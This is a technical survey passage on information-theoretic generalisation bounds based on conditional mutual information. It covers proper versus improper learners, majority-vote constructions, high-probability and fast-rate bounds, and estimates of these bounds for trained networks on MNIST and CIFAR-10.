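Steinke and Zakynthinou conjectured that the factor ln n is unnecessary, so that every class of VC dimension d has a proper learner with a CMI of at most c·d, where c is a universal constant. The learner's training error may exceed the minimum by order √(d/n) in general, or by order d/n when the class contains a perfect classifier. The strongest version of the conjecture requires zero training error when there is a perfect classifier. Thresholds supported that version, since the learner that returns the smallest point labelled 1 has a CMI of at most 2 ln 2.

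Within months, Haghifam and colleagues refuted both versions for the perfect case by proving that no function of d alone can bound the CMI of proper learners for every class. If a proper learner had a CMI of at most f(d) and a training error of at most cd/n, its expected error would be at most (2cd + 3f(d))/n. For a fixed probability of success, order 1/ε examples would then be enough to bring the error below ε. But Bousquet, Hanneke and others had found classes for which every proper learner needs order (d/ε) ln(1/ε) examples to bring the error below ε with more than 99% probability. For small enough ε, this contradicts the 1/ε bound.

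A simple class illustrates the difficulty. Each classifier assigns the label 1 to exactly one of 1,801 inputs and 0 to the rest, so the VC dimension is 1. Suppose the true classifier is chosen at random, the input it labels 1 never occurs, and the other 1,800 are equally likely. After n = 10,000 draws, every training label is 0 and about seven of the 1,800 have not appeared. A proper learner must label some input 1. It cannot distinguish the correct input from the others it hasn't seen, so it chooses correctly only about 14% of the time. Otherwise it mislabels an input that does occur, and its error is 1/1,800. The expected error is about 0.00048, nearly five times 1/n. With a suitable number of inputs for each n, the expected error is of order ln(n)/n.

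An improper learner can predict 0 everywhere until it sees a 1. Its expected error is at most about 0.37/n for any distribution over these inputs. The logarithm therefore comes from the requirement to return a member of the class. *Towards a Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Generalization* adds that switching to evaluated CMI doesn't help proper learners either.

Haghifam and colleagues replaced the refuted conjectures with two weaker ones. The first is that any class with a proper learner whose error is of order d/n also has a proper learner whose CMI is of order d. The second covers every class but allows improper learners.

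### Classes where a proper learner avoids the logarithm

Halfspaces are one class for which a proper learner, the support vector machine, reaches the optimal rate. The support vector machine is a stable compression scheme, so the bound on its CMI does not depend on n.

*Towards a Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Generalization* uses the *star number* to identify a broader family of such classes. The star number is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains some labelling and every labelling that differs from it at exactly one input. Thresholds have star number 2. If two neighbouring points are labelled 0 and 1, moving the threshold can change either label without changing the other.

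The star number limits how much a learner reveals if it outputs its whole *version space*, the set of all classifiers in the class that fit the training data. If the star number is s, all but at most s training examples can be deleted without changing this set. An argument similar to the one for stable compression schemes shows that the set contains at most 2s ln 2 nats of information about the selection bits, for n ≥ s. The same limit applies to any minimiser that chooses from the version space without using the data again, such as the midpoint learner for thresholds.

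If the star number is infinite, the version space can reveal a constant fraction of the bits. This happens with n equally likely inputs, all labelled 0, and a class made up of the all-zero classifier and the n classifiers that label a single input 1. The version space shows which inputs are missing from the training set. A ghost's input is missing with probability about 0.37, and its pair's bit is then known. For 10,000 examples, the known bits add up to about 2,500 nats. A learner that always returned the all-zero classifier would reveal nothing.

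A large star number is therefore a problem for publishing the version space, but not for every learner. Halfspaces in two or more dimensions have an infinite star number, because a line can separate any single point on a circle from the rest, but the support vector machine has a low CMI. For classes with a finite star number s, the same paper also constructs a minimiser with a CMI of order d log(s/d), which does not grow with n.

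### Evaluated CMI of consistent learners

For a learner that makes no training errors, proper or not, the paper relates evaluated CMI to the expected population risk R:

(2/3) R ≤ evaluated CMI / n ≤ h(R) + R ln 2,

where h is the entropy of a coin. The upper limit follows from looking at one pair at a time. With probability 1 − R, both losses are zero. Otherwise the ghost's loss is 1, and the ghost is equally likely to be in either position. The entropy of the two losses is h(R) + R ln 2, and the entropies of the pairs add up to at least the information.

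As n grows, the error of a consistent learner goes to zero if and only if its evaluated CMI grows more slowly than n. This condition doesn't determine how fast the error falls. For R = 0.001 and n = 10,000, evaluated CMI is between 6.7 and 86 nats.

The paper shows that error and evaluated CMI per example do not always vanish at the same rate, even for a consistent learner. Let all labels be 0 and the inputs be uniform between 0 and 1. The learner calculates a position c from the far decimal places of its training inputs. It predicts 1 on the interval of length 1/n starting at c (wrapping around at 1), except at training points, and 0 everywhere else. Its error is 1/n. But c depends on the selection in a practically unpredictable way, so the mistakes can fall on almost any ghost, and their location carries information of order ln n. Evaluated CMI per example is therefore of order (ln n)/n,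 which vanishes more slowly than the error.

The learner of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth faces the same difficulty. It uses a *one-inclusion graph*:

1. Take the n training inputs and the new input, and draw a node for every labeling that the class can give to these n + 1 inputs.
2. Link two labelings if they differ at exactly one input.
3. Give every link a direction so that at most d links leave any node. A class of VC dimension d always allows this.
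4. Find the labelings that agree with the n known labels. If there is only one, it supplies the prediction. If there are two, a link connects them, and the learner chooses the labeling that the link points to.

We hold out each of the n + 1 inputs in turn. The learner makes a mistake only when the link for that input points away from the node of the true labeling. At most d links point away from that node, so at most d of the n + 1 predictions are wrong, and the expected error is at most d/(n + 1). The learner is improper because it predicts each new input separately, so its predictions together need not match any classifier in the class.

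With the usual pairs, the paper bounds the evaluated CMI of this learner by d ln((n + 1)/d) + 2d ln 2. For d = 10 and n = 10,000, that is 83 nats, which gives an error bound of 0.012 instead of 0.001. The leave-one-out bound of Haghifam, Moran and colleagues is tighter, at about 0.0011, because it divides the information by ln(n + 1).

That settled the rate for one kind of supersample. Hanneke and Wang (2026), in *The optimal information complexity of VC Learning*, note that leave-one-out evaluated CMI has had few other applications, perhaps because it is restricted to learners that make no training errors.

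### A majority vote of five learners

Hanneke and Wang remove the logarithm for pairs by making thinly spread errors much rarer. They start with any base learner whose expected error after training on m examples is at most R(m) for every distribution that some classifier in the class labels perfectly. Their algorithm shuffles the n training examples, divides them into five equal parts, trains the base learner once on each part and takes a majority vote of the five resulting classifiers.

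Before training, the algorithm also changes how often each example occurs. It draws n/5 random numbers from 1 to n, with repetition allowed, and copies their pattern of repeats. If a part begins with the examples a, b, c, d and the pattern is "first, second, first, third", the base learner trains on a, b, a, c. Each part then has the same distribution as n/5 independent draws from the n training examples, so the guarantee R(n/5) applies with the training set as the population. Hanneke and Wang need this step because their result covers the worst supersample, whose candidates need not be a random sample.

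The proof has five steps:

1. Fix the supersample, the shuffle and the pattern of repeats, so that only the selection bits are random. The evaluated CMI is at most the sum, over all 2n candidates, of the entropy of whether the vote is wrong there.
2. The five base learners depend on different selection bits, so they are independent of each other.
3. Consider a candidate in the first part. The first base learner might always be wrong there, because its training depends on that candidate's bit. A wrong vote needs three wrong learners, so at least two of the other four must be wrong. There are six ways to choose two out of four. If each is wrong with probability p, the vote is wrong with probability at most 6p².
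4. Each base learner makes at most 2nR(n/5) errors on average over the candidates outside its own part. The expected number of candidates where it errs with probability above 2⁻ʲ is therefore at most 2ʲ · 2nR(n/5).
5. For candidates where the base learners err with probability about 2⁻ʲ, the vote errs with probability of order 4⁻ʲ, which has an entropy of order j · 4⁻ʲ. Multiplying by the number of such candidates gives order j · 2⁻ʲ · nR(n/5). The sum of j · 2⁻ʲ over all j is 2, so the total is of order nR(n/5).

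Three learners would not be enough for this argument. If the first were always wrong on a candidate, a mistake by either of the others would make the majority wrong, which would happen with probability of order p.

To see the effect of squaring, suppose a learner makes 20 errors on average among the 20,000 candidates for n = 10,000. The entropy depends on how widely those errors are spread:

| Candidates at risk | Probability of an error at each | Entropy with one learner (nats) | Entropy if two independent learners must both err (nats) |
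|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1/2 | 28 | 22 |
| 320 | 1/16 | 75 | 8.2 |
| 2,560 | 1/128 | 117 | 1.7 |
| 20,000 | 1/1,000 | 158 | 0.3 |

With one learner, spreading the errors increases the entropy, which is where the logarithm comes from. With two, the entropy falls.

If the base learner's error is of order d/m, as with the one-inclusion graph, nR(n/5) is of order d. The vote therefore has an evaluated CMI of order d, and its expected training error and expected population risk are both of order d/n. Hanneke and Wang note that the proof uses only 0–1 losses, so it also covers classifiers with more than two labels, with the Daniely–Shalev-Shwartz dimension in place of the VC dimension.

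Three learners are enough when the guarantee is an average over random supersamples. The ghosts are then fresh data from the distribution, so the base learner's guarantee applies to them. If the base learner's expected training error is also at most R(m), its errors are limited on all the candidates, including those in its own part. The vote is still wrong only if two learners err independently, and the algorithm needs neither the shuffle nor the repeats.

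### Sample sizes at which the result helps

The explicit bound for five learners is 1,920 · nR(n/5) bits, or about 1,331 · nR(n/5) nats. With the one-inclusion graph as the base learner, R(n/5) is just under 5d/n, so the bound is about 6,650d nats. This is below the cap of n ln 2 only when n exceeds 9,600d, which is 96,000 examples for d = 10. It is below d ln n only when ln n exceeds 6,650, which means n above roughly 10^2,890.

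Much of the constant 1,920 comes from overcounting. The proof treats every group of candidates in step 4 as if it had its maximum size, although all the groups share one total number of errors. It also uses a count that covers four parts for the candidates in one part. Correcting both lowers the constant to about 64. The vote then has a smaller limit than d ln n once n exceeds about 10^96, which is still far larger than any real dataset.

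The following table gives upper bounds on the expected error for d = 10. The column for the minimiser uses CMI/(n ln 2). The columns for the vote use the bound with constants 2 and 3, because the vote may make training errors.

| Training examples | Minimiser, CMI of d ln n + 2 | Vote, constant 1,920 | Vote, constant 64 | One-inclusion graph, direct proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.014 | Vacuous | 0.71 | 0.001 |
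| 1 million | 0.0002 | 0.20 | 0.007 | 0.00001 |
| 100 million | 0.000003 | 0.002 | 0.00007 | 0.0000001 |

The last column also shows that the theorem does not give an independent proof of the optimal rate. Its proof assumes a base learner whose error is already of order d/n, which earlier work established by other means. Even for the vote itself, a direct argument gives a much better bound. The vote is wrong only where at least three of the five learners are wrong, so its expected error on new data is at most (5/3) R(n/5), or 0.008 for 10,000 examples. Hanneke and Wang show that evaluated CMI with ordinary pairs can express the optimal rate for every class of finite VC dimension. Before their result, it was not known whether any proof of this kind had to include an extra logarithmic factor for some classes.

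The conjecture for CMI itself, with improper learners allowed, remains open. The vote does not settle it, because a classifier can contain information about its training data that its losses do not. For example, the base learner could be the one that encodes its training examples in the digits of a threshold. A majority vote of five thresholds is the same classifier as their median, so it keeps the digits of the median threshold. About 18% of the training set can be recovered from those digits, which amounts to roughly 1,250 nats of CMI for 10,000 examples, and the CMI grows in proportion to n.

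## Guarantees that hold with high probability

Most of the bounds so far limit the average generalisation gap over training sets and the algorithm's randomness. Someone who uses a single trained model needs a limit on that model's gap, and the average can be small even if a few models have very large gaps.

Suppose that half of all examples have the label 1, and that an algorithm trains on n = 10,000 examples with continuous inputs. With probability p = 0.01 it stores its training set, repeats the stored labels and outputs 0 for every other input. Otherwise it returns a fixed classifier with an error rate of 10%. The expected generalisation gap is only 0.005, but one run in a hundred produces a model with a training error of 0 and an error of 50% on new data. The CMI is pn ln 2, or 69.3 nats, because the stored data reveal every selection bit and the fixed classifier reveals none.

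Steinke and Zakynthinou use an example of this kind to show a limit of their framework. For any value of CMI, some algorithm with that CMI overfits completely with probability CMI/(n ln 2), or roughly CMI/n. CMI alone therefore cannot guarantee a lower failure probability.

CMI does give a weak guarantee through Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity exceeds k times its mean with probability at most 1/k. Applied to the bound on the squared gap, it gives

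P(|gap| ≥ ε) ≤ (3 CMI + 2) / (ε²n).

In the example, this limits the probability of a gap of 0.5 or more to 8.4%, while the true probability is 1%. The guarantee weakens quickly at higher confidence, because the limit on the gap grows like 1/√δ as the failure probability δ shrinks. At δ = 1%, the limit is 1.45, which is vacuous. Researchers usually reserve the term "high-probability bound" for bounds that grow no faster than ln(1/δ) as δ shrinks.

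### Three statements from one inequality

There are three kinds of guarantee to distinguish:

- *On average:* the gap is small when averaged over training sets and the algorithm's randomness.
- *PAC-Bayes:* with probability at least 1 − δ over the data, the gap is small when averaged over the models that the algorithm might return from those data.
- *Single-draw:* with probability at least 1 − δ over the data and the algorithm's randomness, the gap of the one model returned is small.

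The example shows the difference between PAC-Bayes and single-draw guarantees. For almost any training set, the gap averaged over possible models is about 0.005, apart from sampling noise. A PAC-Bayes guarantee can therefore hold for all but one training set in a million, even though one model in a hundred is useless. Now suppose the algorithm uses the digits of the first training example, instead of an internal coin flip, to determine whether it memorises. Then 1% of training sets have an average gap of 0.5, and the PAC-Bayes guarantee has to account for them. For a deterministic algorithm, the PAC-Bayes and single-draw guarantees are the same.

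Hellström and Durisi (2020), in *Generalization Bounds via Information Density and Conditional Information Density*, derive all three from one inequality. It replaces CMI, which is an average, with the quantity being averaged. For a model w, bits u and supersample z, the *conditional information density* is

i(w, u | z) = ln(P(w | z, u) / P(w | z)).

The density measures how much more likely the algorithm is to return w from the actual selection than from a random one. In the example, it is 0 for the fixed classifier and n ln 2 ≈ 6,931 nats for the memoriser. Its average is the CMI, 69.3 nats.

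Let f be the average ghost loss minus the average training loss, as in the proof of the basic bound. That proof showed that when the model is paired with fresh bits, the average of exp(tf) is at most exp(t²/(2n)). Multiplying by e^{−i} inside the average converts the real distribution of model and bits into this independent one, so under the real distribution

E[exp(tf − t²/(2n) − i(W, U | Z))] ≤ 1.

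By Jensen's inequality, the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponential. Applying this to all the random quantities gives tE[f] − t²/(2n) − CMI ≤ 0, and choosing the best t gives the familiar bound E[f] ≤ √(2 CMI/n). For the PAC-Bayes version, Hellström and Durisi apply Jensen's inequality only to the algorithm's randomness, then use Markov's inequality for the data. For the single-draw version, they use only Markov's inequality.

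The first published version of this argument contained a mistake. Markov's inequality holds for a value of t fixed in advance, but the best t depends on the information term, which varies with the data. Hellström and Durisi repaired the proof in a published correction by working with f², which covers all values of t at once. For a fixed model and supersample, the average of exp((n − 1)f²/2) over the bits is at most √n. The two high-probability bounds then have the form

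|f| ≤ √((2/(n − 1)) · (information + ln(√n/δ))),

where f also stands for its average over models in the PAC-Bayes case. The repair adds ln √n to the information, which is 4.6 nats for 10,000 examples. The following table applies the bounds to the example with δ = 5%, where ρ is the algorithm's output distribution for the actual selection and ρ̄_Z its average over all selections:

| Guarantee | Information term | Confidence term | Limit in the example |
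|---|---|---|---|
| On average | CMI | None | 0.118 |
| PAC-Bayes | D(ρ‖ρ̄_Z) | ln(√n/δ) | 0.124 |
| Single-draw | i(W, U given Z) | ln(√n/δ) | 0.039 for the fixed classifier, 1.18 for the memoriser |

The single-draw bound is small for the good model and vacuous for the bad one. Lowering δ to one in a million raises the PAC-Bayes bound only to 0.132.

Both high-probability bounds limit the difference between the ghost loss and the training loss. The ghost loss equals the population risk on average but fluctuates around it for a single model. Hellström and Durisi account for this fluctuation by using δ/2 in the bound on f and adding √(ln(4/δ)/(2n)), which is 0.015 in the example.

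### Limits that do not depend on the observed data

The density and the KL divergence vary with the data, so an analyst who wants to know in advance how many examples are enough has to replace them with fixed numbers. The simplest replacement for the PAC-Bayes bound uses Markov's inequality again and gives

√((2/n) · (2 CMI/δ + ln(2/δ))).

The factor 1/δ and the weakness of CMI both return here. Hellström and Durisi improve the dependence on δ by using higher moments of the divergence, which are more sensitive to rare large values. In the example, the divergence is 69.3 nats for every training set, so higher moments remove the factor completely.

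For single draws, they also prove a bound that uses the tail of the density. For any number g that makes the expression valid, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|f| ≤ √((2/n) · (g + ln(2/(δ − P(i ≥ g))))).

In the example, setting g just above zero makes P(i ≥ g) equal to 1%. At δ = 5%, the bound is 0.028. A version that uses the standard deviation of the density instead gives 0.94, because the rare value of 6,931 nats dominates the standard deviation. For δ below 1%, g has to exceed 6,931 and the bound is vacuous, as it should be, since the algorithm fails 1% of the time.

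The conditional *maximal leakage*, L, is a stricter measure that takes the largest density over all selections before averaging over models. Using L changes the single-draw bound to √((2/n)(L + ln(2/δ))). In the example, L is about 6,927 nats, almost as large as it would be if the algorithm always memorised.

For a deterministic algorithm that can return at most N different models from any supersample, L is at most ln N, the same limit that counting gives for CMI. The counting bounds from earlier sections therefore also apply to single models, with slightly larger limits. For the empirical risk minimiser with VC dimension 10 and 10,000 examples, the limit on the expected gap was 0.137. With 99% confidence, the gap of the returned model is at most 0.159, including the allowance for ghost fluctuations. With a failure probability of one in a million, it is at most 0.175.

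### Fast rates when the best model still makes mistakes

All of these high-probability bounds have the information term under a square root. The earlier linear bounds have no square root, but they multiply the training error by a constant above 1. If labels are wrong 10% of the time, the bound with constants 2 and 3 cannot fall below about 20%.

Grünwald and colleagues compare each model with the best one in the class, w*, so that the errors both make cancel. The *excess loss* of w on an example is ℓ(w, z) − ℓ(w*, z), and its expectation is the *excess risk*. Their theorem relies on the *Bernstein condition*, which requires constants B ≥ 1 and β between 0 and 1 such that, for every w in the class,

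E[(excess loss)²] ≤ B · (excess risk)^β.

For β above 0, a model whose risk is close to that of w* must also have nearly the same loss on most examples. Three cases with 0–1 loss show how β depends on the problem:

- If w* labels the data perfectly, the excess loss is 0 or 1 and equals its own square, so β = 1 and B = 1.
- If w* would be perfect except that random noise flips each label with probability q < 1/2, then β = 1 and B = 1/(1 − 2q). With 10% noise, B is 1.25.
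- Suppose inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and the label is 1 with probability x. The best threshold is ½, where the labels are coin flips. A threshold at distance u from it disagrees with it on a fraction u of inputs but has an excess risk of only u², so β = ½.

The condition always holds with β = 0 for losses in [0,1]. Grünwald and colleagues also state that it holds automatically with β = 1 for bounded squared error, but this needs a restriction on the class, such as convexity. If the class contains only the constant predictions ¼ and −¼, and the target is ½ or −½ with equal probability, both predictions have the same risk, so the excess risk is zero. Their losses always differ by ½, however, so the condition fails for every β above 0.

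Let K be the expected KL penalty under an almost exchangeable prior, which may use the unordered pairs but not the selection bits. With the best such prior, K is the CMI. For losses in [0,1] and K ≤ nη, the theorem states that

expected gap ≤ min(1, 2β) · E[excess training risk] + 4 (K/(nη))^{1/(2−β)},

where η is the smaller of 1/4 and about 1/(7.2B), and the excess training risk is the model's training loss minus that of w*. For an empirical risk minimiser this is never positive, and only the last term remains. Its rate runs from (K/n)^{1/2} at β = 0 to K/n at β = 1. The example with β = ½ has a rate of (K/n)^{2/3}.

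The gain comes from a new inequality for a single pair. Let r and r′ be the excess losses on the training example and the ghost. For 0 < η ≤ 1/4, averaging over the selection bit gives

E[exp(η(r′ − r − 3.61 η r′²))] ≤ 1.

The earlier proofs, in effect, replace the squared term with its worst case or include the square of the training loss as well. They then need a very small η, of order 1/√n, to make this term negligible, and that produces the slow rate. Here the square involves only the ghost. The model did not train on the ghost, so the Bernstein condition bounds the expected square. When β = 1, the squared term costs at most half the excess risk, and

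excess risk ≤ ½ · excess risk + excess training risk + K/(nη).

Moving the half to the left side leaves a bound of order K/n.

For thresholds with 10% label noise, K is at most ln(2n). With 10,000 examples, the fast bound on the expected gap is 0.036 and the square-root bound is 0.045. With a million examples, the fast bound falls to 0.0005 and the square-root bound to 0.005.

The high-probability version cannot shrink this fast, because the training error of even a fixed classifier fluctuates by order 1/√n. Grünwald and colleagues therefore add a term of that order that does not contain K. In other PAC-Bayes bounds the penalty is inside the square root, so a penalty that grows with n slows the rate further.

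The separation matters more in theory than in practice. With the published constants, the added confidence term is 24 ln(1/δ)/(η√n), which is 0.997 for the noisy thresholds at 99% confidence with a million examples. The corrected PAC-Bayes bound of Hellström and Durisi gives about 0.009 in the same case, including the allowance for ghost fluctuations. At this confidence and noise level, this slower bound is tighter unless the penalty reaches hundreds of thousands of nats.

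### When an analyst can compute the bound

For some algorithms, a penalty that depends on ghost examples can be bounded even though those examples are never drawn. For instance, every class of VC dimension d has an empirical risk minimiser whose penalty is at most d ln(2n) for any training set and any ghost examples.

For compression schemes that keep k examples, a uniform prior over the models built from k candidates gives a limit of k ln(2n), which is also the limit on their CMI. With k = 10 and n = 10,000, the corrected bound then limits the returned model's generalisation gap to 0.165 with 99% confidence, while the limit on the expected gap is 0.141.

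Grünwald and colleagues extend this to algorithms that are not themselves compression schemes. Suppose a scheme keeps k examples and uses them to build a distribution over models, such as a normal distribution centred on a support vector machine. The final algorithm may use all the data, and its penalty is at most its divergence from that distribution plus k ln(2n). An analyst can calculate both terms from the training set.

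In other cases the bound remains out of reach:

- Computing D(ρ‖ρ̄_Z) exactly requires 2ⁿ training runs as well as the ghosts.
- For a general prior that uses the ghosts, the average penalty depends on the unknown distribution μ.
- In classification, the analyst usually doesn't know β or B, because they depend on the noise in the labels. Setting β = 0 is always valid but gives up the fast rate.
- For algorithms other than empirical risk minimisers, the excess training risk depends on w*, which is also unknown.

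Grünwald and colleagues left a fully computable version of their theorem as an open problem. An earlier bound by Mhammedi, Grünwald and Guedj (2019) is computable and achieves fast rates, but it does not cover every VC class because its priors cannot use ghost samples.

### The change-of-measure inequalities of 2026

A *change-of-measure inequality* limits the probability of an event in one distribution by its probability in another. Here P is the real distribution of supersample, bits and model, Q pairs the model with fresh bits, and E is the event that |f| exceeds some ε. Hoeffding's inequality shows that Q(E) is at most 2 exp(−nε²/2). Hellström and Durisi's tail bound follows from the inequality

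P(E) ≤ γQ(E) + P(e^i > γ), for any γ > 0.

*Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure* (Liu, Fan and Gündüz, 2026) replaces the last term with P(e^i > γ) − γQ(e^i > γ), which is never larger. The old term measures how often the density ratio e^i exceeds γ, and the new one also depends on how far it exceeds γ.

The improvement can be very small. The algorithm in an earlier section that publishes the leading digit of each of its 10,000 training examples with 40% noise has a CMI of about 101 nats, and its density varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 14 nats. At 99% confidence, the old inequality limits |f| to about 0.168, and the new one lowers this limit by less than 0.001. For the memorising example, the two inequalities are practically identical because the density ratio is far above any useful γ.

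Liu and colleagues derive their inequalities by considering an observer who learns only whether E happened. By the data-processing inequality, the divergence between two coins with probabilities P(E) and Q(E) cannot exceed the divergence between P and Q. With KL divergence, this gives

P(E) ≤ (CMI + ln(1 + Q(E)(e^c − 1)))/c, for any c > 0.

This version only matches the best earlier inequality, but it is useful for supersamples. For the memorising example, it shows that the probability of |f| being at least 0.5 is at most 5.6%. Markov's inequality gave an upper bound of 8.4% for the gap itself.

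The same inequality can also limit how often an observer recovers the selection bits. A random guess gets all 10,000 bits right with probability 2^{−10,000}, so c can be almost n ln 2, and the probability of recovering every bit is at most about CMI/(n ln 2). In the example this bound is 1%, which equals the probability that the algorithm memorises. The probability of recovering at least 90% of the bits is at most 1.9%. A related bound uses *Rényi divergence*, which gives more weight to rare large densities. When this divergence is small enough, the probability of recovering a fixed fraction of the bits, greater than one half, falls exponentially with n.

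Another result concerns an observer who sees one example at a time and decides whether it was used for training. Suppose that, with probability 0.99, the observer says "yes" to at least 90% of the training examples. If the CMI grows more slowly than n, then for large n the observer must also say "yes" to more than 80% of fresh examples, with probability close to 0.99. In an earlier result by Sefidgaran and colleagues, the corresponding probability was at most about 0.9 × 0.99.

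### Choosing a guarantee and repeating the training

An average bound is enough for comparing algorithms, or for showing how many examples are sufficient for a method. The PAC-Bayes guarantee suits a system that draws a new model for each prediction, since its users experience the average over models. A company that trains one model and deploys it needs the single-draw guarantee. If the algorithm is a compression scheme or has few possible outputs, the counting bounds give a single-draw guarantee that is only slightly looser than the average bound. Otherwise a small CMI isn't enough, and the analyst has to bound the tail of the density or the maximal leakage.

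Steinke and Zakynthinou remark that repetition can almost always turn a moderate chance of success into a high one, but this depends on how one chooses among the runs. In the example, training ten models and keeping the one with the lowest training error makes failure more likely, because the memoriser is chosen whenever it appears among the ten, which happens in 9.6% of cases. Fresh validation data make it easy to tell an error of 10% from one of 50%, so a good model can be identified if either of two runs produces one. Both runs fail with a probability of only 1 in 10,000.

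Rerunning the algorithm on the same training set helps only if the failure comes from the algorithm's internal randomness. If the digits of the first training example trigger the memorising, every run on that training set fails, so each repetition needs a new one.

The validation data also give a high-probability guarantee without an information term. For k models and m validation examples, Hoeffding's inequality implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model's validation error is within √(ln(2k/δ)/(2m)) of its population risk. With ten models, 1,000 validation examples and 99% confidence, this limit is 0.062.

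## Estimating a supersample bound for a trained network

A validation set limits a model's error, but it doesn't show how much the model's behaviour depends on which examples it trained on. To estimate that dependence, an analyst can make the ghost examples real and train the network many times. Harutyunyan, Raginsky and colleagues (2021), in *Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms*, set out a procedure that later experiments reuse with small changes:

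1. Set aside 2n examples from a dataset.
2. Group them at random into n pairs, which form the supersample.
3. Draw many sets of n selection bits, for example 30.
4. Train the network once for each set, on the n examples that the bits select.
5. After each run, record the network's loss on all 2n candidates.
6. For each pair, tabulate the losses against the selection bit. Calculate the information from the table, with observed frequencies in place of probabilities.
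7. Insert the information into one of the inequalities, together with the average training loss if the inequality needs it.
8. Repeat everything with new supersamples and average the results.

After 30 runs, the table for one candidate might look like this:

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate used for training | 14 | 1 |
| Candidate left out as a ghost | 12 | 3 |

The information in this table is 0.020 nats. The square-root bound for a single loss is then 0.20, and the difference between the two error rates is 0.13. With one fewer ghost mistake, the information would be only 0.006 nats.

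The analyst has to record results for both training examples and ghosts. Harutyunyan and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that memorises its training set and makes the same prediction everywhere else. The algorithm overfits, but its predictions on the ghosts never vary, so those predictions alone carry no information about the bits.

### Experiments with different sample sizes

Harutyunyan and colleagues looked for cases where a large network generalises well from few examples. In one task, a convolutional network with about 200,000 parameters learned to tell handwritten 4s from 9s. In another, they took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. Later papers repeated both tasks and added a linear classifier on artificial data, where extra examples and training runs take almost no compute.

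| Task | Training examples, n | Supersamples × selections for each n |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST 4s and 9s, convolutional network | 75 to 4,000 | 5 × 30 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 1,000 to 20,000 | 1 × 40 in 2021, 2 × 40 later |
| Gaussian data, linear classifier | Up to about 200 | 50 × 100 |

The 2021 bound used the information in the network's predictions. On the digits it was below 1 even with 75 training examples, and the results were similar for a wider network with about 3 million parameters. Training on the digits was deterministic because the random seed was fixed, and bounds based on the weights are vacuous in that case. On CIFAR-10 the bound was about three times the measured generalisation gap at every sample size. With 20,000 examples, for instance, the gap was 5% and the bound was 16%.

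Three later papers improved on these figures. Hellström and Durisi used losses instead of predictions and replaced the square-root inequality with binary KL, which gave clearly tighter bounds on both image tasks. Every network trained on up to 1,000 digits reached zero training error, and the bound specific to that case was tighter still. With 4,000 digits, some networks made errors on the training data, so that bound no longer applied.

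Wang and Mao then improved on binary KL for both tasks by adding terms for how much the training losses vary and using the information in one loss of each pair. On the artificial data, when the training error was near zero, calculating the loss-difference information separately for each supersample gave a tighter bound than ignoring the supersample. The reverse was true when the training error was high.

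The best of these results is from 2025, when the bound of Dong and colleagues matched the measured error on all three tasks. As explained earlier, this match follows arithmetically when the losses are rounded. For 0–1 loss, the linear bound for a single loss was almost as close. For cross-entropy limited to the range 0 to 1, the older bounds were visibly looser.

### Training time, random labels and network design

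A useful bound should also change with the gap when something other than n changes. Harutyunyan and colleagues trained the digit network with Langevin dynamics for 40 epochs and compared their prediction-based bound with the 2019 bound of Negrea and colleagues. The 2019 bound was tighter until about epoch 12, then became very large. Test accuracy levelled off after 16 epochs, and from then on the prediction-based bound stayed close to the gap.

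On CIFAR-10 with 20,000 examples, the difference appeared sooner. After one epoch, the generalisation gap was about 0.02, the prediction-based bound about 0.1 and the 2019 bound about 0.45.

Early in training on the digits, however, the prediction-based bound was large even though the gap was almost zero. Later bounds by Hellström and Durisi and by Wang and Mao reduced this problem but did not remove it.

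Random labels, by contrast, produce a large gap at the end of training. Hellström and Durisi replaced none, half or all of the digit labels with random ones. The networks still reached a training error of zero or nearly zero, although no classifier can do better than 50% on new data when all the labels are random. Their bounds gave what they call "somewhat reasonable" estimates of the test error, whereas earlier bounds for random labels had been vacuous. Dong and colleagues flipped up to 15% of the labels, and their bound again matched the error.

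Hellström and Durisi also varied the network's learning rate, width and depth. With 75 training examples, these choices noticeably changed the test error, and the bounds were highest and lowest at the same settings as the error. With 4,000 examples, the test error varied much less.

### A leave-one-out estimate

Rammal and colleagues estimated the leave-one-out version for a pretrained ResNet-18 on two tasks, MIT-67 (photographs of 67 kinds of indoor scene) and Oxford Pets (photographs of cat and dog breeds). They left out ten examples, one at a time, and retrained with three random seeds. They estimated the information with their noise-based formula, applied to the predictions as well as to the weights, instead of tabulating losses.

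| | MIT-67 | Oxford Pets |
|---|---|---|
| Training error | 0 | 0 |
| Test error | 0.339 | 0.134 |
| Reported bound from weights | 9.65 | 8.51 |
| Reported bound from predictions | 0.493 | 0.514 |

The weight-based figures can't be values of the published bound. The information about which example is missing is at most ln n, so a bound of 9.65 would require more than 10⁸⁰ examples. The figures may be the information itself, in nats, in which case the bounds would be about 2.2 and 2.1, which are still vacuous. The same correction would hardly change the prediction-based figures, because √(x/2) is almost equal to x when x is close to 0.5.

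The prediction-based bounds are not vacuous, but the bound is higher for Oxford Pets than for the other task, even though the test error on Oxford Pets is less than half as large. Adding more noise to the predictions lowers the bound but raises the test error, so the analyst has to choose a noise level that balances the two.

### Estimates that are too high

An estimate of mutual information from a table of counts can't be negative, so when the true value is zero, chance differences between the rows make the estimate too high on average. For a two-by-two table from N runs, the average excess is about 1/(2N) nats, or 0.017 nats for 30 runs. If a network has error rates of 5% on training examples and 15% on ghosts, the true value for one loss is 0.0145 nats, which is less than this excess.

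The formula is an approximation for large N, and here it is slightly too optimistic. If the candidate is a training example in exactly 15 of 30 runs, the estimate averages about 0.034 nats. At that value, the Jensen–Shannon inequality bounds the error on new data at 22%, while the true error is 15%. Reducing the excess to a tenth of the true information would take about 345 runs for each supersample.

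The excess depends on how much the results vary between runs. If a trained network classifies a candidate correctly in all 30 runs, the candidate's table has entries in only one column and the estimate is exactly zero. Predictions vary much more early in training. If the four possible pairs of predicted digits are equally common and independent of the selection bits, there is no generalisation gap, but the square-root bound still averages nearly 0.3 with 30 runs.

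This may explain much of the trouble in the early epochs. Hellström and Durisi suggest that overestimating the information is one possible cause. Another possible cause is that the 2019 bound takes its square root separately for each value of the training randomness, which may help early on.

An analyst can check for the excess by shuffling the recorded bits and recalculating. Any information still measured after shuffling is due to chance. Subtracting it makes the estimate more accurate on average, but some estimates will then be too low, and the bound calculated from them may fall below the true one.

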